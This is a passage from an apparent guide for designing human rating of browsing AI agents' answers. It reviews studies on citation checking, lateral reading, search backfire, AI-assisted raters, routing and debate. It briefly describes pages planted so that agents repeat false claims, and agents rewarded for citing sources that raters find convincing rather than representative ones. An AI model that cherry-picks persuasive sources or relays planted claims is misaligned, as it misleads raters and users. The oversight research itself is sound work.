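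A high support rate doesn't make an answer accurate either. Agnoli and colleagues also scored the health summaries against criteria written by physicians, and found practically no correlation (0.01) between those scores and the share of supported statements. Summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them. This was a blunt test because most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions, which checking citations can't detect. But a rater who checks only the citations would miss those omissions too.

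### Quotes, highlights and bare links

A rater can check more claims if each takes less time. Worledge and colleagues tested how an answer's wording affects the time needed to check its claims. They had GPT-4 write several versions of each answer from the same source passages. One version was mostly word-for-word quotations. Others paraphrased the quotations, condensed them, or added information that wasn't in them. The researchers also tested Gemini and a system that combined GPT-4 with a Google citation tool.

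Researchers timed annotators as they decided whether the sources cited for each sentence fully supported it. The annotators saw the sentence next to excerpts from those sources, with the cited words highlighted. Quotations were the fastest to check. Paraphrasing them added more than 40% to the time, and sentences from the GPT-4 system with the citation tool took about three times as long. The pattern held among sentences judged fully supported, so the extra time wasn't just spent on unsupported ones.

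A quotation is quick to check because software can confirm that the words appear on the page. The rater then only has to check that the context doesn't change their meaning. With a paraphrase, the rater also has to decide whether it means the same thing as the original passage.

Quoted answers also had fewer citation errors. Three of their 1,383 citations were wrong, all because the quotation was out of context. The condensed answers had 23 wrong citations out of 998, and the sample from Gemini had 28 out of 244.

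The remaining problems in the quoted answers were also easier to see. A sentence without full support usually had no citation at all, which a rater notices immediately. In the condensed answers, such a sentence usually had citations that supported part of it, so the rater had to read the sources to find what was missing.

However, people found quoted answers less useful. These answers averaged 57 words, compared with 33 for condensed ones, and sometimes listed facts without drawing the conclusion the question asked for. The extra length also offset some of the time saved on each sentence. Worledge and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, which is to quote the most important information and write the rest normally.

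The study measured speed and did not test whether quotations help people catch errors. It also left out systems such as Perplexity that cite an entire page, so it offers no direct comparison with a bare link. Checking a bare link is presumably slower still, because the rater has to open the page and find the passage before starting the comparison that the researchers timed.

Highlighting can save time in other tasks. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a language model highlights the facts from the question that it uses in its answer. People checking answers to arithmetic and reading problems took nearly 25% less time when they could see the highlights. The paper also cites earlier research in which good highlights saved time but poor ones made people less accurate. Highlighting a cited page carries the same risk, because marking the sentence that matches the claim may draw attention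 away from a qualifier two lines below.

Showing people better evidence doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a study in which 26 researchers worked with AI-written answers about scientific papers, once with ordinary citations and once with a display that compared the answer's claims with evidence from the papers. The researchers trusted the answers less with the display but edited the text in much the same way. The paper attributes the similar editing to time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface.

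A rating task can avoid some of these problems by showing the passage next to the claim, with enough of the surrounding page to give context and a link to the rest. For the Harnwick injury figure, the display should include the row with the two totals and the headings that identify the streets and the years. The rater could then find the error in less than a minute.

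## Judging the source and looking for evidence the answer leaves out

A claim that matches its cited page can still mislead if the page is wrong, partisan, outdated or unrepresentative. A rater has to look beyond the cited pages to check for these problems, as with the Harnwick sentences about drivers' speeds and the 12-town study.

### How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar site

Lateral reading means judging a web page by leaving it and looking up what others say about its author and its claim. Wineburg and McGrew introduced the term in *Lateral Reading* (2017) after watching 45 people evaluate live websites: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with PhDs, and 25 first-year Stanford students. The participants thought aloud and could search wherever they liked.

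In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has perhaps 200 to 500. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 15 of the 25 students chose the College.

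Seven historians commented on the references at the bottom of the College's article, and several said the references made them trust the article more. Four of the ten references were to an online dictionary, two news blogs and an advocacy group.

Another task involved an article on minimumwage.com that argued against raising wages. One fact-checker investigated the site as follows:

1. She looked at the article for six seconds, then opened the "About" page, which named the Employment Policies Institute as the site's parent.
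2. She opened the institute's own site in a new tab. It described itself as a nonprofit research organization, which she called "profoundly not helpful".
3. She searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results, and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a reference site about lobbying and public relations. The entry described the institute as one of several front groups created by a public relations firm.
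4. She followed the entry's citation to a public radio story and searched the text for the institute's name to confirm this.
5. She returned to the original article, a little over two minutes after she started.

The firm, Berman and Company, lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's site mentioned the firm, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed the connection.

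| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Share who traced the wage site to the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken by those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Average score for finding who paid for a lawsuit, out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to find the name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

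The fact-checkers were the slowest group in the lawsuit task, partly because they read the search results before clicking on any. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint. One student took the funder's name from a site run by a teachers' union that opposed the lawsuit, without commenting on the site's slant. A fact-checker skipped that site, found the name on Wikipedia and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*, and took 16 seconds longer than the student.

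The groups were small, and the sites in the first two tasks suited lateral reading because their names and appearance concealed an agenda. The fact-checkers also knew a lot about publications and search engines, and a rater may not. One historian tried to look up minimumwage.com but typed "minimum wage.com" with a space, and got a page of results from the organization she was investigating. Putting the exact name in quotation marks and adding a word such as "funding" would probably have helped.

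### What training achieves

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies that taught people to judge sources, 14 of them using lateral reading. Lateral reading lessons improved results by 0.55 standard deviations on average, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 71% of untrained people. But the effect varied so widely across studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from a modest harm (−0.34) to a very large benefit (1.44).

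Across all the teaching methods, training improved people's search behavior by 0.51 standard deviations but their judgments of credibility by only 0.29. The second figure matters more for ratings, because a rater can search diligently and still misread what turns up. *Measuring what matters*, a study of ninth-grade students, found that the share of answers showing an attempt at lateral reading rose from 7% before five hour-long lessons to 61% afterwards. But when judging a website that denies humans are responsible for climate change, some students looked up its funders and decided that money from companies like Exxon Mobil made it more credible.

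People may also know how to check a source but not do it. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) studied 2,278 Canadian students taking a course called CTRL-F, and found that before the course, students who preferred lateral reading strategies rarely used them. According to the program's own summary, *The Evidence*, use of lateral reading rose from 11% to 59%, and the skills lasted at least six weeks.

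Shorter training has been less effective. Martini, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, showed Italian classes a 20-minute video on lateral reading and click restraint. The video did not significantly improve students' judgments of science posts on Instagram. The few students who said they had read laterally were more accurate, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

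*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a trial with 2,666 German adults, found small improvements, some indistinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer clearly ahead because the untrained group had improved too.

A rating project should not expect much from a short training video. Practice on live pages is more likely to help, and a form where raters record who publishes the source and where they learned this would at least show whether they looked.

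### When searching makes a false claim more convincing

Simply telling raters to look a claim up can backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles with or without searching online. The correct answer for each article was the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of articles that participants rated as true.

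| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, with the same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, with Google searches required and recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

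In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their verdict to "true" after searching. Among those who had wrongly believed a false article, only 5.8% changed their verdict to "false".

Searching made people more willing to believe true articles as well as false ones, so it didn't always make them worse at telling the two apart. Belief rose slightly more for true articles in the first and fifth experiments, and more for false articles in the other three.

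Poor search results are the most likely cause. In the fifth experiment, searching increased belief in false articles among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This doesn't prove that poor results were the cause, because people chose their own search terms and those who got poor results may have differed in other ways.

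Search wording made a large difference to the results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of those results were the original article, but even with it excluded, the figures were 57% and 18%.

These findings have limits. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles with a clearer verdict, the effect pointed the same way but was no longer significant in two of the four experiments they retested. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a much smaller study of 104 people, searching made misleading videos seem less credible.

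Participants in Aslett and colleagues' experiments also got little guidance on how to search. In the German trial, one group learned a strategy for checking claims online, and there was no sign that it backfired. So the problem seems to be untrained searching, which is what raters will do if told only to "look it up".

Better instructions would tell raters to search in their own neutral words. A rater who pastes in an agent's sentence will probably get pages with the same wording, including the ones the agent read, and could mistake them for confirmation. If the first results are poor, another search is worth trying. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), rewording weak first queries by drawing on the whole results page improved the results.

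### Pages written to be found

Some publishers exploit gaps in what search engines can find, which researchers call data voids. Aslett and colleagues describe low-quality outlets that repeat a distinctive phrase in their stories and encourage readers to search for it. Because few reliable sites use the phrase, the search returns mostly pages that promote the same story.

One article in the fifth experiment warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the participants' searches that included the phrase "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered".

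The same technique could work on a browsing agent, which also depends on search results. An agent asked about the "engineered famine" may search for those words and find mainly pages that present it as fact. A publisher who wanted AI systems to repeat a claim could write a page that answers the expected question in a few quotable sentences. This could work even if hardly anyone visited the page. Aslett and colleagues studied people using ordinary search engines between 2019 and 2021, so their figures don't show how often agents cite such pages.

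A planted page can easily pass the support check, because its author wrote it to be cited. A rater should be suspicious if the distinctive phrase appears only on a cluster of similar sites, if several near-identical pages appeared within days of each other, or if nothing outside the site confirms that its author or publisher exists. The quickest test is to search again without that phrase. If the story is important and true, somebody has probably reported it in ordinary words.

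### Several pages with one origin

An answer may cite five pages for a figure that all five took from the same press release, so the citations are only one piece of evidence.

The difference is large. Suppose a rater is undecided about a figure, and each source is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. If three sources each found the figure for themselves, the odds multiply:

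$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = 1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

Suppose a figure is as likely to be true as false before a rater checks any sources. Three independent sources then report it, and each is three times as likely to do so if the figure is true as if it is false. The figure now has about a 96% chance of being true. If two of the sources copied the third, the chance is only 75%, and it stays at 75% even if a hundred more sites copy it.

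Copying can also make a weak source look respectable. Wineburg and McGrew describe a fourth-grade textbook that made the unsupported claim that thousands of African Americans fought for the Confederacy. The author told the *Washington Post* that she had done her research on the internet, where her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. Anyone who found the claim on that website and in the textbook might have thought that two independent sources agreed.

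To count origins, a rater must ask where each page got its information. Pages that share an odd phrase, a quotation or a mistake probably share a source. Even good fact-checkers can end up with only one origin. The woman who investigated minimumwage.com read SourceWatch and the radio story, but both relied on the same *New York Times* reporter's account of visiting the institute and seeing no sign that it had an office of its own. The account was good evidence because the reporter had been there, but the radio story confirmed only that SourceWatch had described it correctly.

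### Searching for omitted evidence

The cited pages may not be a fair sample of the evidence, especially if training has rewarded the agent for choosing sources that raters find convincing. A rater can look for what is missing in five steps:

1. Turn the claim into a neutral question and search for that.
2. Search for the opposite claim, in the words that someone who believed it would use.
3. Look for reviews that combine many studies, and for official figures. Check whether either is newer than the cited page.
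4. Trace each important figure to whoever first measured or calculated it, and see how they did it.
5. Stop at a time set in advance, and write down what the searches were and what they found.

The second step needs some care, because a search for the opposite of almost any claim will find somebody who believes it. What matters is whether those sources had a good way of finding out. (An AI system that argues the other side could do part of this search for the rater.)

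A time limit is necessary because no search can prove that contrary evidence doesn't exist. But finding nothing is still informative if the search was good. Let p be the chance, before searching, that an important contrary study exists, and s the chance that the search would find it if it did. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the study exists is:

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a contrary study exists, and a search would find it 60% of the time if it did. An unsuccessful search then lowers the chance to about 15%. A hasty search that would find the study only 20% of the time lowers it to about 26%. The rater should therefore write "found nothing in ten minutes" and list the searches used, rather than write that no contrary evidence exists.

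Ten minutes is a reasonable starting point for checking a claim that decides the question. Most of the fact-checkers' tasks took less time, although identifying a site's backers is easier than finding an unnamed study.

### The two Harnwick sentences

To check the claim that drivers now travel 7 miles per hour slower, the rater leaves Safer Harnwick's press release and searches for the group's name in quotation marks. If a local newspaper reports that the group campaigned for the lower limit, the group has a reason to publicize favorable figures, but this figure could still be correct.

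The rater then traces the figure to the volunteers' readings. If the newspaper and two road safety blogs repeat the figure but all three link to the release, the figure still has only one origin. The rater checks the county's website for official speed measurements and finds none.

The right label is "cannot tell" because the evidence is too weak either way. If the county had automatic counters on all the affected streets and they recorded a fall of 2 miles per hour, the label would be "contradicted", because the counters are much better evidence than one afternoon of readings.

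To check the sentence about the 12-town study, the rater starts with a neutral search, such as "effect of 20 mph limits on injuries", then searches for "20 mph limits no reduction in injuries". Suppose the second search finds the study of 160 towns.

When two studies disagree about whether lower speed limits reduce injuries, the larger one isn't automatically right. The rater should check whether both looked at the same kind of speed limit and the same injuries, and whether each compared towns that lowered the limit with similar towns that kept the old one. A review that covers both studies would help. If neither study has an obvious flaw, the claim that lower limits reduce injuries is "disputed".

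If an answer reports only the smaller of two studies, its sentence about that study is still "supported", so the rating form needs a separate place to record the omission. The rater should name the missing study there so that somebody else can check whether it matters.

### When to choose "disputed" or "cannot tell"

"Disputed" and "cannot tell" are both verdicts on whether the claim is true. "Disputed" means the rater found credible evidence on both sides, and "cannot tell" means the rater did not find enough evidence to decide.

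| What the rater found | Label |
|---|---|
| Sound studies of the same question reach different conclusions. | Disputed |
| The only evidence is weak, and there is nothing better to compare it with. | Cannot tell |
| The best source is behind a paywall, or time ran out. | Cannot tell, with the reason |
| A much stronger source gives a different figure for the same thing. | Contradicted |
| Many studies agree, and a site with no evidence of its own objects. | Supported |

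Raters need to be able to answer "could not determine". In Aslett and colleagues' first experiment, that was the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers for 16 of 155 articles. A form that offers only "true" and "false" would force raters to guess in cases like these, and nobody reading the results could tell which ratings were guesses.

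## Giving raters AI help: what to show them and which claims to send them

An AI system can do much of a rater's searching. Within a minute or so, it could find the county's report on Harnwick, copy the row with the injury totals and look up other studies of speed limits. It could also judge the claims itself. The people running a project then have to decide which of the AI's verdicts to accept without asking a person, and how much of the AI's work to show the raters who judge the remaining claims.

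The main danger is over-reliance, which means following an AI's judgment when it is wrong and doing worse than one would have alone. A rater who would have approved the 38% figure without help has not over-relied. So to detect over-reliance, researchers have to compare raters who get help with raters who don't, and look separately at the claims the AI gets wrong.

### Sending people the claims the AI is least sure about

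Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied what AI help to show raters and which claims to send them. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

The researchers then trained a version of Gemini to check the sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 40 runs remained and 24 gave "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

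The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also recruited 475 people through Prolific, who could search the web but got no help from the AI. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

Raters did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the raters' majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' verdicts on these 280 sentences and the AI's on the other 1,638. This method, called routing, raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

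The gain depends on the share of claims that go to people, s, and on how much better people are than the AI on those claims:

$$\text{routed accuracy} = \text{AI accuracy on all claims} + s \times (\text{people} - \text{AI on the routed claims})$$

Here s is 280 out of 1,918, or 14.6%, so the total is

$$87.7 + 0.146 \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 89.3$$

Sending raters more claims lowers overall accuracy if the AI is more accurate than they are on the extra claims. In this study, splitting claims between raters and the AI beat using the AI alone only when the confidence cutoff was below about 74%.

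The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which they acknowledge. This probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. A range of cutoffs worked, so the gain is unlikely to be a fluke, but another project would have to find its own cutoff.

Routing also doesn't correct the AI's confident mistakes. The figures imply that about 205 sentences still had the wrong label after routing, and that no rater had seen about 125 of them. If a checker misread the county's report in the same way on nearly every run, it would approve the 38% fall in injuries with high confidence, and the claim would never reach a person. A project that uses routing therefore also needs someone to audit a sample of the confident verdicts.

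### Which parts of the AI's work to show

Jain and colleagues next tested nine ways of helping the raters, with a tenth group that got no help. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. The table shows results for five of the ten groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
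| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed AI cases | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

(The paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in another. The lower figure fits the breakdown by right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.)

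Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. It raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong, perhaps because the AI can find a useful page even when it reaches the wrong verdict. The researchers could not confirm this explanation because they sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict and did not assess the evidence separately.

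Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters more accurate when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, they did much worse than people with no help, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded this display was harmless.

Showing raters the AI's verdict with a confidence score caused significant harm, while showing the verdict alone did not. This is surprising because the AI was unsure about every one of these sentences, so the score should have made raters more cautious. Both the instructions and the display also warned raters that the AI could be wrong.

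Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than those who were offered the same bonus but had no AI help.

Showing raters one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't made no significant difference. Raters may have ignored the arguments. This display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and nobody had trained the model to argue for a given side, so it was a weak test of debate.

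To find out what evidence could add to routing, the researchers repeated the evidence display with more raters per sentence. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. The same calculation as before gives

$$87.7 + 0.146 \times (84.5 - 60.5) \approx 91.2$$

which matches the reported 91.3% apart from rounding. This is the study's best result, but the evidence may not deserve all the credit. People from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of these raters had practised, while the 89.3% came from raters in the first round.

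### What happened when raters had more practice

A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. It drew on the same pool of people, who had done several of these tasks by then. Without any help, individual raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%.

Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the verdicts and confidence scores, lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. With routing and majority votes, accuracy on the full set was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with everything shown. So practised raters without AI help came within one percentage point of the study's best result.

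Jain and colleagues suggest that better raters may need a different kind of help. Another possible explanation is that some of the unassisted raters had already learned what good evidence looks like from the AI's earlier examples, since people could join more than one experiment. Either way, a display that helps new raters can be useless to them a few weeks later.

### Passages or explanations

An older experiment clearly shows the same trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people 20 claims each to judge as true or false. The claims came from a collection that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that software had retrieved for each claim. Others saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had generated from the same paragraphs, and GPT-3.5's answers were right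 78% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | When it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| An AI explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and an explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| AI explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% | – |

Overall, people were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with an explanation, and the explanation took less than half as long to read. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Many said they found it convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted the AI because they knew nothing about the subject.

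Showing the passages next to the explanation didn't solve this. People who saw both took as long as those who saw only the passages, and were right on 43% of the claims the AI got wrong, compared with 54%. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be chance, but there was no sign that adding the explanation helped.

The figures also show how good an AI has to be before explanations are worth showing. Let p be the share of claims on which it is right. Explanations give higher accuracy than passages if

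$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1-p)$$

which means that p must be above about 70%. The same calculation for DeepMind's raters, comparing quoted evidence with the full reasoning and verdicts, gives about 74%. These cutoffs are rough because they assume that people's accuracy in each column would stay the same if the AI improved. But they help to explain why verdicts are such a bad fit for routed claims. Routing sends people exactly the claims on which the AI is often wrong, and on DeepMind's 280 it was right only 60.5% of the time.

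Two-sided explanations removed most of the over-reliance. People did better when the ordinary explanation was wrong but worse when it was right, because they had to choose between two arguments and GPT-3.5 could make the false one convincing. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The argument for it repeated that he ranks third "according to the evidence from Wikipedia", and the argument against it correctly gave his rank as fifth. Some participants believed the argument for the false claim.

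A newer study had more favorable results for explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people consider eight claims that an AI system had judged true or false. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Some people also got an explanation of the verdict, some got an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, and the rest got only the verdict and a confidence score.

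When the AI was wrong, people accepted its verdict 39.5% of the time if they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% if they saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5% if they saw neither. The differences weren't significant, so explanations did not noticeably increase over-reliance.

But participants didn't have to say whether the claim was true. They could either use the AI's verdict or "do more research", so anyone with a doubt could easily avoid judging the claim. Si and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer, as raters usually do. The explanations also made people less likely to open all the evidence, which the acceptance rates don't show. With an explanation, 55% to 57% of people opened all of it, compared with 83% without one.

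Probably the most useful finding for a rating project is that only three of the 208 people never opened any of the evidence. In the Theta experiment, where the sources were links to outside websites, most people never opened one. The studies differ in other ways, but putting the evidence in the same window as the claim takes little effort and seems to get people to look at it.

Participants in Warren and colleagues' study also treated statistics as a sign of reliability. Although the researchers had removed the sources' names, one participant described trusting evidence that had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". Raters should therefore see the source of each quotation, because otherwise they will guess it.

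### When the AI says it isn't sure

An AI checker often can't reach a verdict, and people may misread that. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, people either saw no fact checks, saw checks written by people, saw checks by ChatGPT, or could click to see ChatGPT's check.

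ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It was much worse on true headlines, labeling only three true and four false, and giving uncertain answers on 13.

The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Checks written by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which is not a significant change.

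ChatGPT caught 90% of false headlines, but its checks were no use because they rarely persuaded people that true headlines were true. Nearly all of the benefit of the human checks came from doing that. Even the human checks barely changed how many false headlines people believed. This is a reason not to read the result as a general comparison of human and AI fact-checkers, since a newer AI with web search would presumably confirm far more true stories.

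The effects of individual verdicts are more relevant to raters. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it was unsure about them. The second figure rests on only two headlines, so its size is doubtful, but the increase suggests that a rater may take "I can't rule this out" as mild support.

People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's checks were also more likely to believe false headlines when they viewed the checks, even if ChatGPT had correctly called the headlines false. DeVerna and colleagues point out that this doesn't show viewing the checks caused the belief. People may have chosen to see checks of headlines they already found plausible.

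### Critiques and checking guides

An AI critique lists what may be wrong with an answer and leaves the verdict to the rater, which seems safer than having the AI give one. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an early study in which people who saw AI critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate, though, because a critique can also list flaws that don't exist.

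Recent tests have found smaller benefits. In Wen, Lou and colleagues' *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), 32 people, most of them experienced data annotators, answered exam questions that were hard for them. In one condition they first read two AI answers, and in another they also read two AI critiques of those answers. Each test had 64 questions.

| Questions and AI model | Correct with AI answers only | Correct with answers and critiques |
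|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 34 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44 of 64 | 45 of 64 |
| English reading, smaller model | 38 of 64 | 43 of 64 |

Critiques raised the scores by one to five questions, which could easily be chance. Having the AI critique its own critiques as well lowered the scores to 35, 42 and 41.

Critiques may also make raters' scores more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is very weak evidence, since it comes from one paper and four people. But the possibility matters for projects that rely on majority votes, because voting works when raters make different mistakes, and one misleading critique could lead them all to make the same one.

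The AI could also tell raters what to look up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and then spent up to about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

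The people with the list were right 73% of the time and the people without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so anyone who had accepted every answer without research would have scored slightly better than the average participant. Ten other people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers also got 73%.

Experts thought only about 40% of the questions on the lists would send a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better guide might still help. More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that people took any page that supported part of the answer as a reason to believe all of it.

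Raters of browsing agents can't avoid this completely, because they see the agent's answer first. But a second AI system that agrees with the answer would make it worse. In another experiment in the same paper, people who first read AI arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but not overall.

Better displays can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were about as accurate as before. Raters' opinion of an aid is therefore a poor guide to whether it works.

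### Labels that raters only have to approve

Some projects try to save time by filling in the AI's label and asking the rater to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this on subjective labeling tasks with 410 people. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they did make them more confident and shifted their labels strongly toward the AI's.

This is a particular problem if the project then uses those labels to measure the same AI. On some categories, the model's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was as much as 0.56 higher when measured against the assisted labels than against labels from people who had worked alone. The model hadn't improved, but its score rose because the people grading it had started to agree with it.

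Seeing the AI make mistakes may not be enough to make raters more careful. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI system's labels on tables of emissions data. Errors in the first three tables did not clearly change how they treated the next seven. People with a less favorable attitude to AI were more accurate because they left fewer of its errors in place. However, over half of the participants didn't answer the questions about attitudes.

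### What to display and when to test it again

DeepMind's study is the best guide available for this kind of task, but it covers only part of a rater's job. Its raters judged single sentences, so they never had to notice a missing study or decide whether a whole report was misleading. They were also crowd workers not selected for fact-checking skill, and specialists may use the same help differently.

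The correct labels also came from people. If the three trained raters and the crowd shared a misconception, the AI would have been marked wrong when it was right. And "can't confidently assess" counted as an error, although it may be the most sensible answer for some claims.

The AI checker dates from 2024, and newer ones are probably more accurate. They could leave fewer claims, perhaps none, on which people do better than the AI. Routing claims to people is worthwhile only while some of these remain.

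For now, a project should show raters the relevant passages and their sources, and leave out the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score. Raters checking the Harnwick injury figure would see the row from the county's report, without a note that the claim is wrong. To use the AI's verdict as well, the project can collect it separately and combine it with the raters' verdicts afterwards, as routing does.

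The project should test the display again whenever one of these things changes:

- the raters, including when the same people have become noticeably better
- the AI system that finds the evidence
- the kind of claim, such as a move from news to medicine
- the confidence cutoff that decides which claims people see

The test needs claims with known answers, labeled by people who did not see the AI's suggestions. The project should give raters AI help or no help at random, then compare results with and without help separately for the claims the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

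Looking at the AI's mistakes separately also makes the test much cheaper. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overall accuracy from 74% to 70%, a project would need about 2,000 ratings in each group. To detect a fall from 61.5% to 45% on the claims the AI gets wrong, it would need about 150. (Both numbers assume independent ratings, so a project in which each person rates many claims needs more.)

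A display that makes raters less accurate when the AI is wrong should be removed, even if their average accuracy looks fine. A display that no longer affects accuracy should also be removed, because every form of help that DeepMind tested made raters slower.

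## Having two AI systems argue before the rater

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. Each system has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, which do the most harm when they go unchallenged. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Nakano and colleagues suggested it as a remedy for cherry-picked references.

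### How a debate works

Most experiments with human judges resemble the procedure in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023):

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and records how likely each seems.
2. Each debater receives one of the answers to defend. Both write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
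3. The judge comments on the statements or asks questions.
4. The debaters reply in turn. Each reply can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations from the source text.
5. The judge revises the probabilities, then ends the debate or asks for another round.

The debaters have the whole source text, but the judge sees only what they quote from it.

A debater can win by exposing a false quotation or an important omission, so each side has a reason to look for these in the other's argument. Debaters who expect this scrutiny also have a reason to argue honestly. The case for debate depends on the assumption that telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

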